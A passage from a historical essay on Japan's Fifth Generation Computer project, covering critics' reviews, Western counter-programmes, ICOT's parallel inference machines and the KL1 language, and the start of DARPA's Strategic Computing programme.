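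They gave six pages to national defence. Their main example was Israel's then-recent destruction of 79 Syrian aircraft without a loss, which they attributed largely to people managing electronic warfare intelligently, and they predicted that computers would do this in future. The example supports the value of skilled operators and good electronics, but no result supported the forecast about computers. A later magazine text by Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, opens with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on knowledge in war and mentions that a US Army field manual of the 1980s quotes him.

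### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, taught at Stanford, as Feigenbaum did. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), printed in the April 1984 issue of *Reason*, he wrote that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. He thought that moving the bulk of computer use to the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years was much more doubtful, because the Japanese had not defined the level of intelligence they wanted or the applications, and some goals, such as common sense, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

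McCarthy's research was on giving programs common sense. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on it and was told that no one was. He doubted that the subject suited engineers under 35 on three-year loans from computer companies. That no one was working on common sense is probably the most useful observation in any of the reviews, because it concerned what people at the laboratory were doing and anyone could have checked it.

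He also objected to the idea that only one country's computer industry could survive the struggle. ICOT had about 40 researchers, a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. He thought the West was ready for a new worry, and that AI was in one of its bursts of publicity, which came about every seven years.

McCarthy based his policy advice on his point about discoveries. He argued that the Apollo programme could follow a single plan, and cut whatever did not serve it, because its managers could see all the way to the end. In AI nobody knew which research would turn out to matter, so such cuts would be disastrous. He credited Feigenbaum and McCorduck with being properly cautious about the kind of project America needed, but he preferred that researchers propose their own goals and funders choose among them. He warned that under a unified government plan the group with the best political skills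 might get its ideas adopted. He also pointed out that the integrated circuits of the day descended from an approach the government had declined to support in 1960.

The objection is strong against a national laboratory with fixed goals but weaker against one that left its researchers free, and a laboratory whose job was to collect existing knowledge might not have needed many discoveries. McCarthy's confidence about the engineering was also open to question. *Fifth Generation Computing 1984* (Aleliunas, Burkowski and colleagues, 1984), a report to the Canadian government on a two-week visit to Japan, described an experiment presented at ICOT's conference that autumn. The researchers had looked for steps in logic programs that could run at the same time. They found at most four to six, which made the programs two to four times faster, but the planners wanted a thousand processors. The Canadians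 stressed that the data were very preliminary and that careless programming might explain the result.

### Weizenbaum's review and the authors' answer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had criticised the ambitions of AI in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His review in *The New York Review of Books* of 27 October 1983 was much more hostile. He began by comparing the authors' warning to intellectuals with Nazi propaganda. This comparison made it easy for the authors to dismiss the rest of the review.

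Weizenbaum recalled that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, had written that machines could already think, learn and create, and would handle the full range of human problems in the visible future. Twenty-five years later, the Japanese were proposing a modest part of this. Weizenbaum thought the prospects for anything like full success were very dim if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He expected some remarkable Japanese hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs.

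Weizenbaum also examined the case for an American programme, which he said the book proposed on the scale of the moon landing. The book quoted a Pentagon official who would fund one if someone could think of a good defence application, and maintained that there were other compelling reasons. Weizenbaum found none in the next forty pages. He told students at the main AI laboratories that their work would probably end up in weapons.

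Feigenbaum and McCorduck had written that the mathematician John von Neumann, in his last published work, argued at length that computers would never exhibit intelligence. Weizenbaum knew of no such document and said that von Neumann's last work was about the nervous system. He also complained that they outlined the arguments against machine intelligence without naming anyone who had made them, so readers could not look them up.

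His objection to their claim that computers produce information was weaker. He wrote that a computer loses information when it adds 2 and 5 to get 7, because nobody can recover the 2 and the 5 from the 7. That is true of addition, but it does not settle whether the output is useful. When MYCIN applied its rules to a doctor's laboratory results, the conclusion already followed from the rules and results, but the doctor might not have known it.

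On 8 December 1983 the magazine printed a reply from Feigenbaum and McCorduck, along with Weizenbaum's response. Their reply was a page of jokes. They said the robot companion for old people, which Weizenbaum had attacked as a horror, was an obvious spoof, and offered him an expert system for recognising spoofs. Weizenbaum pointed out that they had not identified von Neumann's supposed argument or defended the claim about information. Neither side had offered much evidence on the question that mattered most for policy, which was whether a Japanese lead would be permanent.

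### Unger on the Japanese script

J. Marshall Unger, a linguist at the University of Hawaii, thought the West had misread the project's purpose. In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, Unger (1987) traced the project to the difficulty of using Japanese writing on computers. Written Japanese mixes kana, which stand for sounds, with about two thousand Chinese characters, called kanji. By 1984 designers could build computers that stored and printed kanji, though at extra cost. But Unger noted in *Japanese Orthography in the Computer Age* that no method of entering them was nearly as efficient as touch typing.

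The trouble arises because many Japanese words sound alike. *Kikai*, for example, can mean "machine" or "opportunity", and the two words are written with different characters. When a clerk types *kikai*, the computer has to offer both words and let the clerk choose, or work out from the sentence which one fits. A computer that understood the sentence would remove the problem.

Unger thought there was a much cheaper solution. In the chapter *The Price of Tradition*, he wrote that any native speaker could learn to write Japanese in roman letters within a few hours, and that computer users could do so wherever they did not need kanji. He blamed resistance to this mainly on schooling after the Second World War, which had taught nearly everyone that Japanese needed its characters. He concluded that Japan was trying to build an intelligent machine to avoid changing its script. He expected the attempt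 to fail because he did not believe that all meaning can be reduced to information a computer can process.

If Unger was right, Americans and Europeans were racing to solve a problem they didn't have, because they wrote with alphabets. But Hannas (1988), who sympathised with much of the book, noted in *Reviews (I)* that the project's leaders had never stated that solving this problem was their goal, and that Unger had inferred it from their remarks and priorities. Hannas also thought that most of the computing problems Unger listed were large and expensive inconveniences, and he called the chapter on literacy full of non sequiturs, including an attempt to link kanji to violence in schools.

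The planning documents only partly support Unger. JIPDEC's targets included a voice typewriter, which would have bypassed the keyboard. But the Japanese script does not explain why the committee chose logic programming or wanted such fast inference, and it was not among the criteria Furukawa recalled.

Later events suggest that Japan did not need an intelligent computer for this purpose. In *System to suit your character* (Times Higher Education, 2001), Unger wrote that most users began by typing romanised Japanese, although he still found choosing the kanji slow and stressful. Ordinary word processors had made the problem bearable. In 2007 he was still urging more use of roman letters, in a letter to The Japan Times, *Romaji could ease the problem*.

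### Who gained from the alarm

Feigenbaum had the most to gain. Weizenbaum pointed out that he had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. One of them, Teknowledge, specialised in knowledge engineering. A national centre for knowledge technology would have created demand for what he taught and what his companies sold. Lehmann-Haupt mentioned Teknowledge as a credential, but it was also a conflict of interest, so Feigenbaum's estimate of the Japanese threat needed independent support. The conflict does not make his argument wrong, and he had held his views about knowledge since the DENDRAL work.

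AI researchers in general stood to benefit from the alarm. By Weizenbaum's figure, DARPA had by then spent roughly $500 million on computer research, and it soon cited the Japanese project in its own case for Strategic Computing. In 1992 the New York Times reported that American computer scientists had overstated the threat to win government support. The newspaper was judging motives with hindsight, and some researchers surely believed what they said, but they still had an incentive to overstate the threat.

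The Canadian visitors, Aleliunas and colleagues, also reported at the time that researchers in other countries were justifying their proposals by pointing to Japan. They found that ICOT had met its first-stage objectives on schedule, that no single result was technologically breathtaking, and that Japan did not have a lead large enough to make competing pointless. They recommended that Canada immediately create a joint research programme between industry and universities. They worked at the University of Waterloo, which had its own group in logic programming and AI. Their case rested on the possible size of a market that they admitted nobody could estimate.

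The critics had interests too, though smaller ones. McCarthy preferred funding unsolicited proposals, which would have suited people like him who worked on basic problems without a product in view. Unger had long worked on Japanese computer input and favoured romanisation. Weizenbaum was not promoting a programme, but he had published his objections to AI seven years earlier. ICOT's managers probably gained as well, since they had to argue for their budget every year and foreign governments were now treating the project as important.

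### MCC, ESPRIT and ECRC

Some responses began before Feigenbaum and McCorduck published their book. Britain sent a mission to Tokyo early in 1982. That same year, a group of American computer and chip companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) at the urging of William Norris, the head of Control Data. Its first director, Admiral Bobby Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency, set it up in Austin, Texas. The member companies paid for the research and shared the results, much like the consortia on Feigenbaum and McCorduck's list. IBM did not join. McCarthy welcomed MCC because the federal government had until then been almost the only source of money for basic research in computing. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project at MCC called Cyc to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. McCarthy had found nobody at ICOT working on common-sense knowledge.

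The European Community launched the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology (ESPRIT) in 1984. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, had prepared it with twelve large European electronics companies. The first five-year phase had a budget of about 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's unit of account, and the Community paid half. Each project had to include companies from at least two member states, because Davignon wanted firms that had worked mainly within their national markets to cooperate. The programme covered microelectronics, software, office systems and factory automation as well as knowledge processing, so it was a much broader industrial policy than ICOT's. The companies worried about American competitors at least as much as Japanese ones.

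The European Computer-Industry Research Centre (ECRC) in Munich was the most similar to ICOT. Three computer makers, Bull of France, ICL of Britain and Siemens of West Germany, founded it in 1984 and shared its costs. Its researchers worked largely on logic programming but did not base their plans on a new generation of hardware. One of their main contributions was to add constraints to Prolog. Suppose a program must schedule three jobs on one machine. Ordinary Prolog picks a time for each job, finds a clash, goes back and tries again. A program with constraints rules out unworkable times as soon as it places each job, so it tries far fewer schedules. ECLiPSe, the logic programming system whose manual prints the standard LIPS test, began at ECRC.

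## Building parallel inference machines at ICOT, 1982 to 1991

The first computer ICOT's engineers built was not parallel. They later built parallel machines for logic programming, a task John McCarthy had called straightforward engineering in his review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck. It took them most of the project's ten years, three successive designs and a change of programming language.

### The personal sequential inference machine

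Before they designed a parallel computer, ICOT's researchers wanted a good machine for writing Prolog programs, so they designed a single-user workstation called the personal sequential inference machine (PSI). It carried out one inference at a time, and its hardware directly executed KL0, a machine language with the same structure as Prolog.

A Prolog variable may be empty, or it may contain a number at one moment and a list at the next, so the processor has to check its contents before using them. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *MELCOM PSI*, each 40-bit word in PSI had 32 bits for the data and an 8-bit tag, which recorded the data's type and whether the variable had a value yet. The processor could read the tag along with the data, whereas an ordinary machine needs extra instructions for the check.

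ICOT intended the first PSI to match compiled Prolog on a DEC-2060 mainframe, at 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS. That gave one researcher the speed of a computer that many people normally shared, but a faster machine was possible. Tick (1983), in *An Overlapped Prolog Processor*, estimated that a sequential Prolog machine could peak at 450,000 LIPS with existing technology. The comparison favors Tick's machine, which was a paper design timed by hand. Mitsubishi Electric began selling PSI commercially in 1986 and a year later announced PSI II, which had more than three times the performance, or roughly 60,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The processor also shrank from more than ten circuit boards in the first PSI to three in PSI II, according to Furukawa in the history that Kahaner reprinted.

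Programmers began writing PSI's operating system, SIMPOS, in May 1983. They wrote all of it in ESP (Extended Self-contained Prolog), which adds object-oriented features to Prolog, so that one part of a program can inherit the abilities of another. Uchida (1986) reported that about 40 people were working on version 3.0, that the source code had passed 200,000 lines, and that the number of PSIs at ICOT, the manufacturers and the universities would exceed 100 within the year. SIMPOS was evidence that a logic language could support a large piece of practical software, at least with object-oriented features added.

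Manuel Hermenegildo, a logic programming researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two and a half weeks at ICOT in 1988. In his trip report, *Research on Parallel Logic Language Implementation and Architecture at ICOT*, he found the system robust, usable and easier to learn than the specialised workstations that American researchers used for LISP, though it did less than those machines and was "not blindingly fast".

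### Why Prolog resists parallel execution

Prolog's backtracking is designed for a single processor. Running alternative clauses on different processors is still fairly easy, since each processor can keep its own copy of the variables.

Running the conditions of a rule in parallel is much harder, because backtracking can change a shared variable after another processor has used it. In the family-tree query, the processor working on the first condition might set Y to Emi, and the processor working on the second would then find that Emi has no children. The first would have to replace Emi with Ken, and any other processor that had used Emi would have to undo its work. On a thousand processors, one wrong value could force processors across the machine to undo their work.

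Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed the project's parallel language. In *Parallelism in Logic Programming* (1989), he was less concerned about the overhead of undoing work than about programs that interact with the outside world. A program cannot take back a line it has printed or an answer it has given a user. If it explored several proofs at once, each proof would need its own printer and user, but only one of each exists.

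ICOT did not have to change languages, since other groups kept Prolog and looked for the parallelism hidden in it. Ueda recalled a big controversy inside ICOT over the choice in 1983 and 1984. He argued that automatic methods might work well on small and medium-sized parallel computers, but that large machines would need new algorithms, which would come only if many programmers could express parallelism themselves. He called this a conjecture. It put a burden on programmers that the planners of 1981 had not planned for, as they had hoped people would soon instruct computers in ordinary speech.

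### From Concurrent Prolog to KL1

In 1981 Keith Clark and Steve Gregory published the Relational Language, the first concurrent logic programming language. In such a language, a program's goals are processes that run at the same time and communicate through shared variables. To determine which clause a process should use, Clark and Gregory borrowed the guard from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A guard is a condition at the front of a clause that must hold before the program may use it.

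Ehud Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog followed, and ICOT published his report on it in 1983, after he visited the laboratory. Clark and Gregory developed their own language into Parlog. ICOT's researchers studied all of these, and in 1985 Ueda proposed Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). A programmer in Concurrent Prolog has to mark where a process may read a variable but not fill it in. Ueda replaced these marks with one rule for every guard, and Furukawa judged the new language simpler than its predecessors and about as expressive.

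Even so, ICOT soon found GHC too general. A guard could call any program, whose own guards could call others, which made GHC hard to run efficiently. During 1985 and 1986 the researchers cut the language down to Flat GHC, in which guards may contain only simple built-in tests. In 1987 and 1988 they added a few features for controlling a real machine and called the result KL1. Ueda (1999), in *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming*, described the language's history as evolution by devolution, because it improved mostly by losing features.

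According to Furukawa, KL1 let the project divide its work between people who built hardware to run the language and people who wrote software in it. The planners had intended a logic language to play this role since 1981, but the division became firm only around the project's sixth year. Furukawa considered GHC the most important achievement for the project's success.

### Merging two streams

A standard example is a program that merges two streams of messages into one. In GHC it has four clauses:

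```
merge([A|Xs], Ys, Zs) :- true | Zs = [A|Zs1], merge(Xs, Ys, Zs1).
merge(Xs, [A|Ys], Zs) :- true | Zs = [A|Zs1], merge(Xs, Ys, Zs1).
merge([], Ys, Zs) :- true | Zs = Ys.
merge(Xs, [], Zs) :- true | Zs = Xs.
```

The notation `[A|Xs]` means a list that starts with A and continues with Xs. Because Xs may be a variable without a value, a list can serve as a stream that a sender keeps adding to. The first clause moves an item from the first stream to the output, then continues merging. The second clause does the same for the second stream. The last two clauses pass on the rest of one stream when the other has ended.

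The vertical bar separates the guard from the body. Everything to its left, including the pattern in the clause's head, is the guard, and `true` means no further test. A guard may inspect the goal's variables but may not fill them in. If a clause could match only by filling one in, the goal suspends until another process supplies the value. Once a guard succeeds, the goal commits to that clause and permanently discards the others.

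Suppose two programs are sending lines to one printer. The goal is `merge(P, Q, Out)`, and none of the three variables has a value yet.

1. Every clause needs to know something about P or Q, so the goal suspends. Prolog would have filled in P with an invented list and carried on.
2. The second program sends the line c by setting Q to `[c|Q1]`. The second clause now matches and the goal commits to it. Out becomes `[c|Out1]`, the printer can print c at once, and the remaining goal is `merge(P, Q1, Out1)`.
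3. The first program sends the line a by setting P to `[a|P1]`. The goal commits to the first clause, and Out1 becomes `[a|Out2]`.
4. The first program ends its stream by setting P1 to the empty list. The third clause matches and joins Out2 to Q1. From now on the second program's lines reach the printer directly.

No process had to take anything back, and the programmer wrote no instructions for waiting or signalling. Programmers in ordinary languages usually have to write such instructions, and mistakes in them are hard to find because they may show up only when events happen in a certain order.

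### What committed choice gives up

Now give the program two finished streams, `[a]` and `[b]`, and require the output to start with b:

```
merge([a], [b], Out), Out = [b|Rest]
```

When Prolog runs the same clauses with a comma in place of the bar, it tries the first clause and gets an output that starts with a. The requirement fails, so Prolog backtracks, tries the second clause and finds the correct answer, `[b,a]`. In GHC both guards succeed, and the system may commit to either clause. If it commits to the first, the output starts with a, the requirement fails, and the system cannot backtrack, so the whole computation fails although an answer exists. On another run it might commit to the second clause and succeed.

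The family-tree query would have the same problem. If the facts about Haru's two children are written as guarded clauses, both match, and the program may commit to Emi and then fail to find the grandchild.

A proof procedure is complete if it can find every answer that follows from the axioms, and sound if every answer it finds does follow. Ueda acknowledged that GHC is incomplete but pointed out that it is still sound. When a GHC program finishes successfully, its result follows from the clauses read as plain logic, but its failure no longer shows that there is no answer.

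This matters little for most programming. Ueda found that most of the procedures people wrote had only one applicable clause at each step. But it matters a good deal for search, where a program must try alternatives to find which ones work. Search was a large part of what the planners meant by inference, so ICOT's researchers had to put it back in by other means. In 1986 they had a compiler that translated certain Prolog search programs into GHC programs that explore all the alternatives together.

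They later adapted van Hentenryck and Dincbas's Prolog method for ruling out impossible values early. In the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, it cut the search to 70 per cent of its former size for eight queens and 58 per cent for twelve. Ueda conceded that ICOT's translation was not very flexible, since it relied on analysing a program before running it.

Körner and colleagues write that the change of language occurred when the project tried to combine parallelism with logic programming. Ueda went further in 1999, writing that concurrent logic languages are primarily languages for concurrent programming that keep the good properties of logic programming wherever possible, and that the name had misled people. ICOT had chosen logic because it seemed to suit both knowledge processing and parallel hardware, but the design of KL1 mostly gave priority to the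 hardware.

### Hewitt's criticism and the reply

Carl Hewitt of MIT objected that languages like GHC were not really logical. He had devised the rival Actor model, in which independent objects compute by sending one another messages. In *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs*, Hewitt (2009) restated an argument that he and Gul Agha had made in 1988 with the Japanese project in mind. When two messages reach a process at nearly the same moment, a circuit called an arbiter determines which goes first. The outcome depends on the physics of the circuit and cannot be deduced from what was known beforehand, so this step in the computation is not a deduction. Hewitt was arguing against Robert Kowalski's thesis that deduction could subsume all computation.

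The merge program fits his description. Nothing in its four clauses implies that c will reach the printer before a.

Kowalski had replied to an earlier version of the argument, and Ueda gave the answer that bears most directly on GHC. He distinguished closed systems, in which a program searches for proofs while the outside world only observes, from open ones, in which the outside world takes part as another process. An open system may allow many proofs, but the world can take part in only the one that actually happens. Each step in that proof is a valid inference from the clauses, although logic does not determine which valid step comes next.

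Hewitt and Ueda disagreed less than it seems. Hewitt was right that the clauses do not determine the result, and Ueda did not deny it. He argued, also correctly, that the result still follows from the clauses, which is a useful guarantee for anyone checking a program. The dispute mattered mainly because the project had promised machines that reason. Few people would say that a merge program is reasoning when it delivers its lines in an unpredictable order, even though it is good software.

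Hewitt also thought that the clause languages called procedures more slowly than object-oriented languages did and that their notation was clumsy. In most languages a programmer can nest one call inside another, but in KL1 every procedure returns its result through an extra variable, like Zs in the merge program, and the programmer must pass these variables from one call to the next by hand.

On speed, he gets some support from the report by Hermenegildo, who was openly fond of logic programming. Hermenegildo found that KL1 ran slower than Prolog even on the Sequent Symmetry, an ordinary commercial computer with several processors that ICOT also used, although KL1 was in many ways the simpler language. He thought ICOT could recover much of the difference with a better compiler.

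### The Multi-PSI

ICOT's first parallel computer, the Multi-PSI, consisted of PSI processors connected by a network. The first version had six processors and ran Flat GHC in 1987, and the second, in 1988, had 64. Each processor had its own memory and was linked directly to its neighbours in a grid, called a mesh. Messages to distant processors passed through the ones in between. Because the processors already existed, the engineers had to design only the network controller from scratch. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported a target of 2 million LIPS for a 64-processor machine by March 1989, or about 31,000 LIPS per processor.

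Getting data from another processor's memory was the slow part. Each processor numbered its own memory locations, so another processor could not use those numbers directly. When one processor sent another a reference to some data, the sender recorded the data in an export table and the receiver recorded the reference in an import table. Every later use of the reference went through both tables, which Hermenegildo thought could be a major source of delay. He also worried that the network might become congested, since it had only one route between any two processors.

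He seems to have been wrong about the network. Nakajima and Ichiyoshi (1990), in *Evaluation of inter-processor communication in the KL1 implementation on the Multi-PSI*, measured the traffic in benchmark programs and found that the network could carry far more than the programs sent. They expected this to remain true for a mesh of 1,024 processors. Their result doesn't contradict his point about the tables, since software on the sending and receiving processors caused that delay.

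### Five designs for the parallel inference machine

For the final stage ICOT designed five versions of the parallel inference machine (PIM). AIST's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, from the Japanese national research institute that now hosts the project's records, gives their specifications:

| Machine | Processors | Arrangement | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of 8, linked as a hypercube | 60 ns (design figure) |
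| PIM/m | 256 | Single processors on a mesh | 65 ns |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of 8, linked by a crossbar switch | 50 ns (design figure) |
| PIM/k | 16 | 4 groups of 4 sharing one memory | 100 ns |
| PIM/i | 16 | 2 clusters of 8 | 100 ns (design figure) |

A cycle is a processor's basic time step. The first PSI's cycle was 200 nanoseconds (ns), or 200 billionths of a second.

In a cluster, eight processors share one memory, so a process can read what another has written without sending a message. Each processor also has a cache, a small, fast store for copies of recently used data. When one processor changes an item, the hardware must cancel or update the copies in the other caches, and the resulting traffic limits how many processors can share a memory. ICOT studied that limit with PIM/k, which had extra layers of cache, and PIM/i, which used a different method of updating.

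Larger machines need a network between clusters. In PIM/p's hypercube, each cluster has a six-digit binary number and a link to every cluster whose number differs in one digit. A message from 000000 to 111111 takes six hops, the most any message in the machine needs. On a 16-by-16 mesh of 256 processors, a message between opposite corners takes 30 hops. A crossbar switch connects any cluster directly to any other, but it grows quickly as clusters are added, which is one reason engineers use it only for modest numbers of clusters.

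PIM/m was the conservative design. It kept the Multi-PSI's architecture so that existing programs would run on it, and its engineers focused on faster components. Machida, Ando and colleagues, most of them from Mitsubishi Electric, described its custom processor, cache and network chips in *A VLSI chip set for a large-scale parallel inference machine* (1993).

PIM/p had a bolder processor design, which combined a small set of simple, fast instructions with a special one for calling short routines with little overhead. Hermenegildo, who saw the design in 1988, noted that the hardware for the special instruction left room for only one processor on each board, while commercial designs fitted two. He advised simulating the alternatives before committing to it.

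That advice was part of his broadest criticism, that ICOT's approach to hardware was "build first-measure later", "if at all". Garbage collection, the recovery of memory that a program no longer needs, was an example. Prolog recovers some memory whenever it backtracks, but KL1 never backtracks, so it uses memory up faster. ICOT attached one bit to each reference to show whether it was the only reference to its data. If it was, the machine could reuse the space immediately.

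Hermenegildo suspected that the scheme might do no better overall than stopping now and then to clear up, and he heard researchers discuss its value based on a single benchmark. He also feared that ICOT would fix the PIM design before it had results from the 64-processor Multi-PSI. The three-stage plan was supposed to let ICOT apply what it learned in each stage to the next, but by his account the schedule was preventing some of that.

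### Spreading the work

To keep processors busy, KL1's system software automatically shared out work within each cluster, and any idle processor could take a waiting goal from the shared memory. Two ICOT researchers, Kumon and Hatazawa, gave this as a reason for having clusters in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (1994), since it left programmers with less work to distribute themselves.

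Between clusters, and on machines like PIM/m that had none, programmers had to place the work themselves. KL1 let them do this by adding a note to a goal. For example, `merge(P, Q, Out)@node(3)` sends the merging to node 3. They could also give goals priorities, so that a processor would run promising work first. These notes affect where and when a goal runs but don't change its clauses. A programmer could therefore write a correct program and then try different ways of distributing it, which was probably the most practical benefit of KL1's design.

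Finding a good distribution was still hard. Hermenegildo estimated that on a PIM a reference to another cluster could take 500 times as long as a local one. At that ratio, a program that goes outside its cluster for one reference in 500 spends half its time on those references. Sending out many tiny goals therefore makes a program slower, while sending out a few large ones leaves processors idle when the goals are unequal. Hermenegildo called this the highest-priority problem in the machine. He argued that there was no point in saving a couple of cycles on an instruction if the next one might have to wait thousands of cycles for its data.

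Ueda described a related difficulty in searches for the best solution to a problem, where processors need to share their results. If they share too rarely, some waste time on hopeless branches, but communicating too often takes time away from the search. The best frequency depends on the hardware, so a program tuned for one PIM might need retuning for another.

### PIMOS

All five machines were to run the same operating system, PIMOS, which ICOT's programmers wrote entirely in KL1 and developed first on the Multi-PSI. It managed files, devices and users' tasks, and included tools for finding errors and showing how busy each processor was.

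In an operating system written in a logic language, all the goals running on the machine are in effect conditions of one large proof, which fails if any one of them fails. One user's mistake would then bring down the operating system along with the faulty program. KL1's designers therefore added the *shoen*, an enclosure around a group of goals, named after the Japanese word for a manor. PIMOS could start a shoen, monitor it and limit its resources from outside, and a failure inside it did not spread beyond it. Shoens could contain other shoens, and the resulting tree let PIMOS spread its own management work over many processors so that no single one became a bottleneck.

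In its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, written at the end of the project, ICOT called PIMOS the first truly practical parallel operating system and thought it basically applicable to machines with up to a million processors. ICOT's own programmers had used PIMOS daily for four years, which gave some support to the claim that it was practical. The claim about a million processors was an extrapolation, since the largest machine ICOT had built had about 500.

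Hermenegildo found the research interesting but advised against spending much more on it, because computers dedicated to one language had sold badly. He understood why ICOT persisted, since a final machine that ran Unix and C like everyone else's would not have been acceptable as the project's result.

### Measured speed

ICOT measured the speed of KL1 programs in reductions per second. A reduction is one step in which a goal commits to a clause and is replaced by the clause's body, so it is the nearest equivalent of a logical inference. ICOT's *Parallel Inference System* gives 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second for one processor of PIM/p or PIM/m, ten to thirty times the speed intended for the first PSI. The test program joined two lists, an operation that also makes up nearly all of the work in the standard test of logical inferences per second (LIPS).

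The figure is generous, because joining lists is about the easiest task for a logic machine. Furukawa's forecasts imply a lower one. He expected a future circuit board to reach 20 million LIPS and said this was 100 times faster than PIM, which puts a PIM processor at about 200,000. He also estimated that a PIM processor was about two and a half times as fast as a Multi-PSI processor. That puts the Multi-PSI processor between 80,000 and 240,000 LIPS, depending on the PIM figure used, well above the 31,000 reported in the trade press.

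ICOT gave the speed of the full 512-processor PIM/p as about 250 million reductions a second, within the range the planners had set in 1981. This figure is the speed of one processor multiplied by 512, so it would hold only if the processors never waited for one another. It is a reasonable upper limit but does not reliably predict the speed of any particular program.

The evidence on real programs is less precise. ICOT reported that its applications ran several dozen to several hundred times faster on the parallel machines than on a single processor. The experiment that the Canadian visitors described in 1984 had found only enough parallelism for a two- to fourfold speed-up. The later results therefore suggest that a new language and programs written for parallelism made a large difference. They also support Ueda's conjecture that programmers would have to design for parallelism, at least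 for the kinds of problem ICOT chose.

ICOT measured its speed-ups against KL1 running on one of its own processors. Hermenegildo insisted that the speed-up should be multiplied by the speed of a single processor. If KL1 ran at a third of the speed of good Prolog on the same hardware, for instance, a program that ran 60 times faster in parallel than on one processor would be only 20 times faster than Prolog. He thought that a parallel system should at least outrun sequential systems of similar cost, and he urged ICOT to compare its machines with other people's Prolog processors and commercial multiprocessors. He found too few such comparisons in 1988.

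### Borrowed engineers and foreign visitors

Most of the people who did this work were on loan from computer makers, which sent young engineers to ICOT for a few years, or from JIPDEC. According to Hermenegildo, MITI paid for all the research, while the companies' contributions covered only ICOT's support services. The ministry therefore owned the results and could publish them, which would have been much harder for a consortium funded by its member companies. From the budget, he calculated that each researcher cost about twice as much as in comparable American consortia, partly, he thought, because ICOT built hardware that Americans would have simulated.

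The staff loans suited hardware better than software. Hermenegildo saw engineers cooperate closely on machines, while a program was often the work of one person. When that person returned to the company, nobody left understood the program well enough to maintain it. Researchers in different laboratories also talked less than they could have. The group studying the theory of program transformation sat across the hall from the compiler writers, who badly needed such techniques, but some of the group's work did not address the delays that were slowing KL1 down. Universities had only a small part, which Hermenegildo attributed to their reliance on the Ministry of Education for money.

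MITI wanted foreign researchers involved from the start. Furukawa, one of ICOT's research directors, also looked after its international services, according to a *Biography Summary* of him. Some visitors, including Hermenegildo, came for a few weeks as guests of ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi. Others stayed longer. Tick, who had designed the fast Prolog processor on paper in 1983, came with joint support from ICOT and the US National Science Foundation. Hermenegildo singled out Tick's results as an example of the comparisons with outside work that ICOT needed more of.

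Visitors seem to have had the most influence early on. Shapiro came in the project's first year, while the choice of language was still open, and his Concurrent Prolog became one of the models for GHC. By the time Hermenegildo arrived, ICOT had settled on the language and was well into designing the PIMs. He confined himself to implementation details because he thought it might not be appropriate to propose a change of direction at that stage.

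## Strategic Computing in the United States, 1983 to 1993

At the Tokyo conference of 1981, critics had urged Japan's planners to start with applications and develop the general-purpose machine from them. DARPA came closer to this approach with Strategic Computing, which it started in 1983. The programme aimed to build three military systems and demonstrate them on scheduled dates, and its managers expected this work to lead to better chips, parallel computers and AI software. Over ten years, DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme, on top of its ordinary computing budget.

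*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the book in the early 1990s but withdrew its support before the historians had finished. The official who cancelled the support reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. The historians never saw all of DARPA's files, but former employees gave them papers they had kept in attics and garages.

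### Kahn, Cooper and the Japanese threat

Robert Kahn, an engineer known for his work on computer networks, took charge of DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office in 1979, two years before the Tokyo conference. He accepted the job on condition that the office's budget would grow, because he wanted to restore the basic research that DARPA had cut in the 1970s. He also thought that chips, computers with many processors, and AI were close to major advances, and that universities lacked the money to pursue all their good ideas.

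Robert Cooper, who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, became DARPA's director in July 1981. He thought DARPA's computing money produced too many university papers and too few products. Kahn brought him the idea of a large new programme that autumn, just as the Japanese were announcing theirs.

In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for about $650 million to $730 million over six years and used Japan to justify the size of the programme. He pointed out that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on AI-based technology and had needed only a decade to overtake American makers of memory chips. When he revised the proposal in May 1983, he named the Soviet Union as the rival instead of Japan. The executive summary of DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), justified the programme by the needs of American forces fighting larger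 armies and did not mention Japan.

Congress worried more about Japan than Kahn or Cooper did. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He expected Japan to do to American computer makers what it had done to American car makers, and he recommended giving DARPA much more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. Edward Feigenbaum, who with Pamela McCorduck had raised the alarm about Japan, testified to another House committee and compared DARPA to MITI.

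Kahn and Cooper had visited Japan and come back believing that the Japanese were far behind in computing and AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper presented Japan as a threat anyway. He later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. Congress approved the programme, and President Reagan signed the bill on 8 December 1983.

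The New York Times reported in 1992 that American computer scientists had overstated the threat. Cooper's admission is better evidence of this, because he was describing his own conduct. Others were sincerely alarmed, including Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon. Roland and Shiman also count Japan among Kahn's reasons for wanting more money. Kahn would have asked for a bigger budget without the Japanese project, and he would probably have received some of the increase through the Reagan administration's defence build-up. Japan seems to have affected how much he got and how quickly.

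### Pulling the technology from the top

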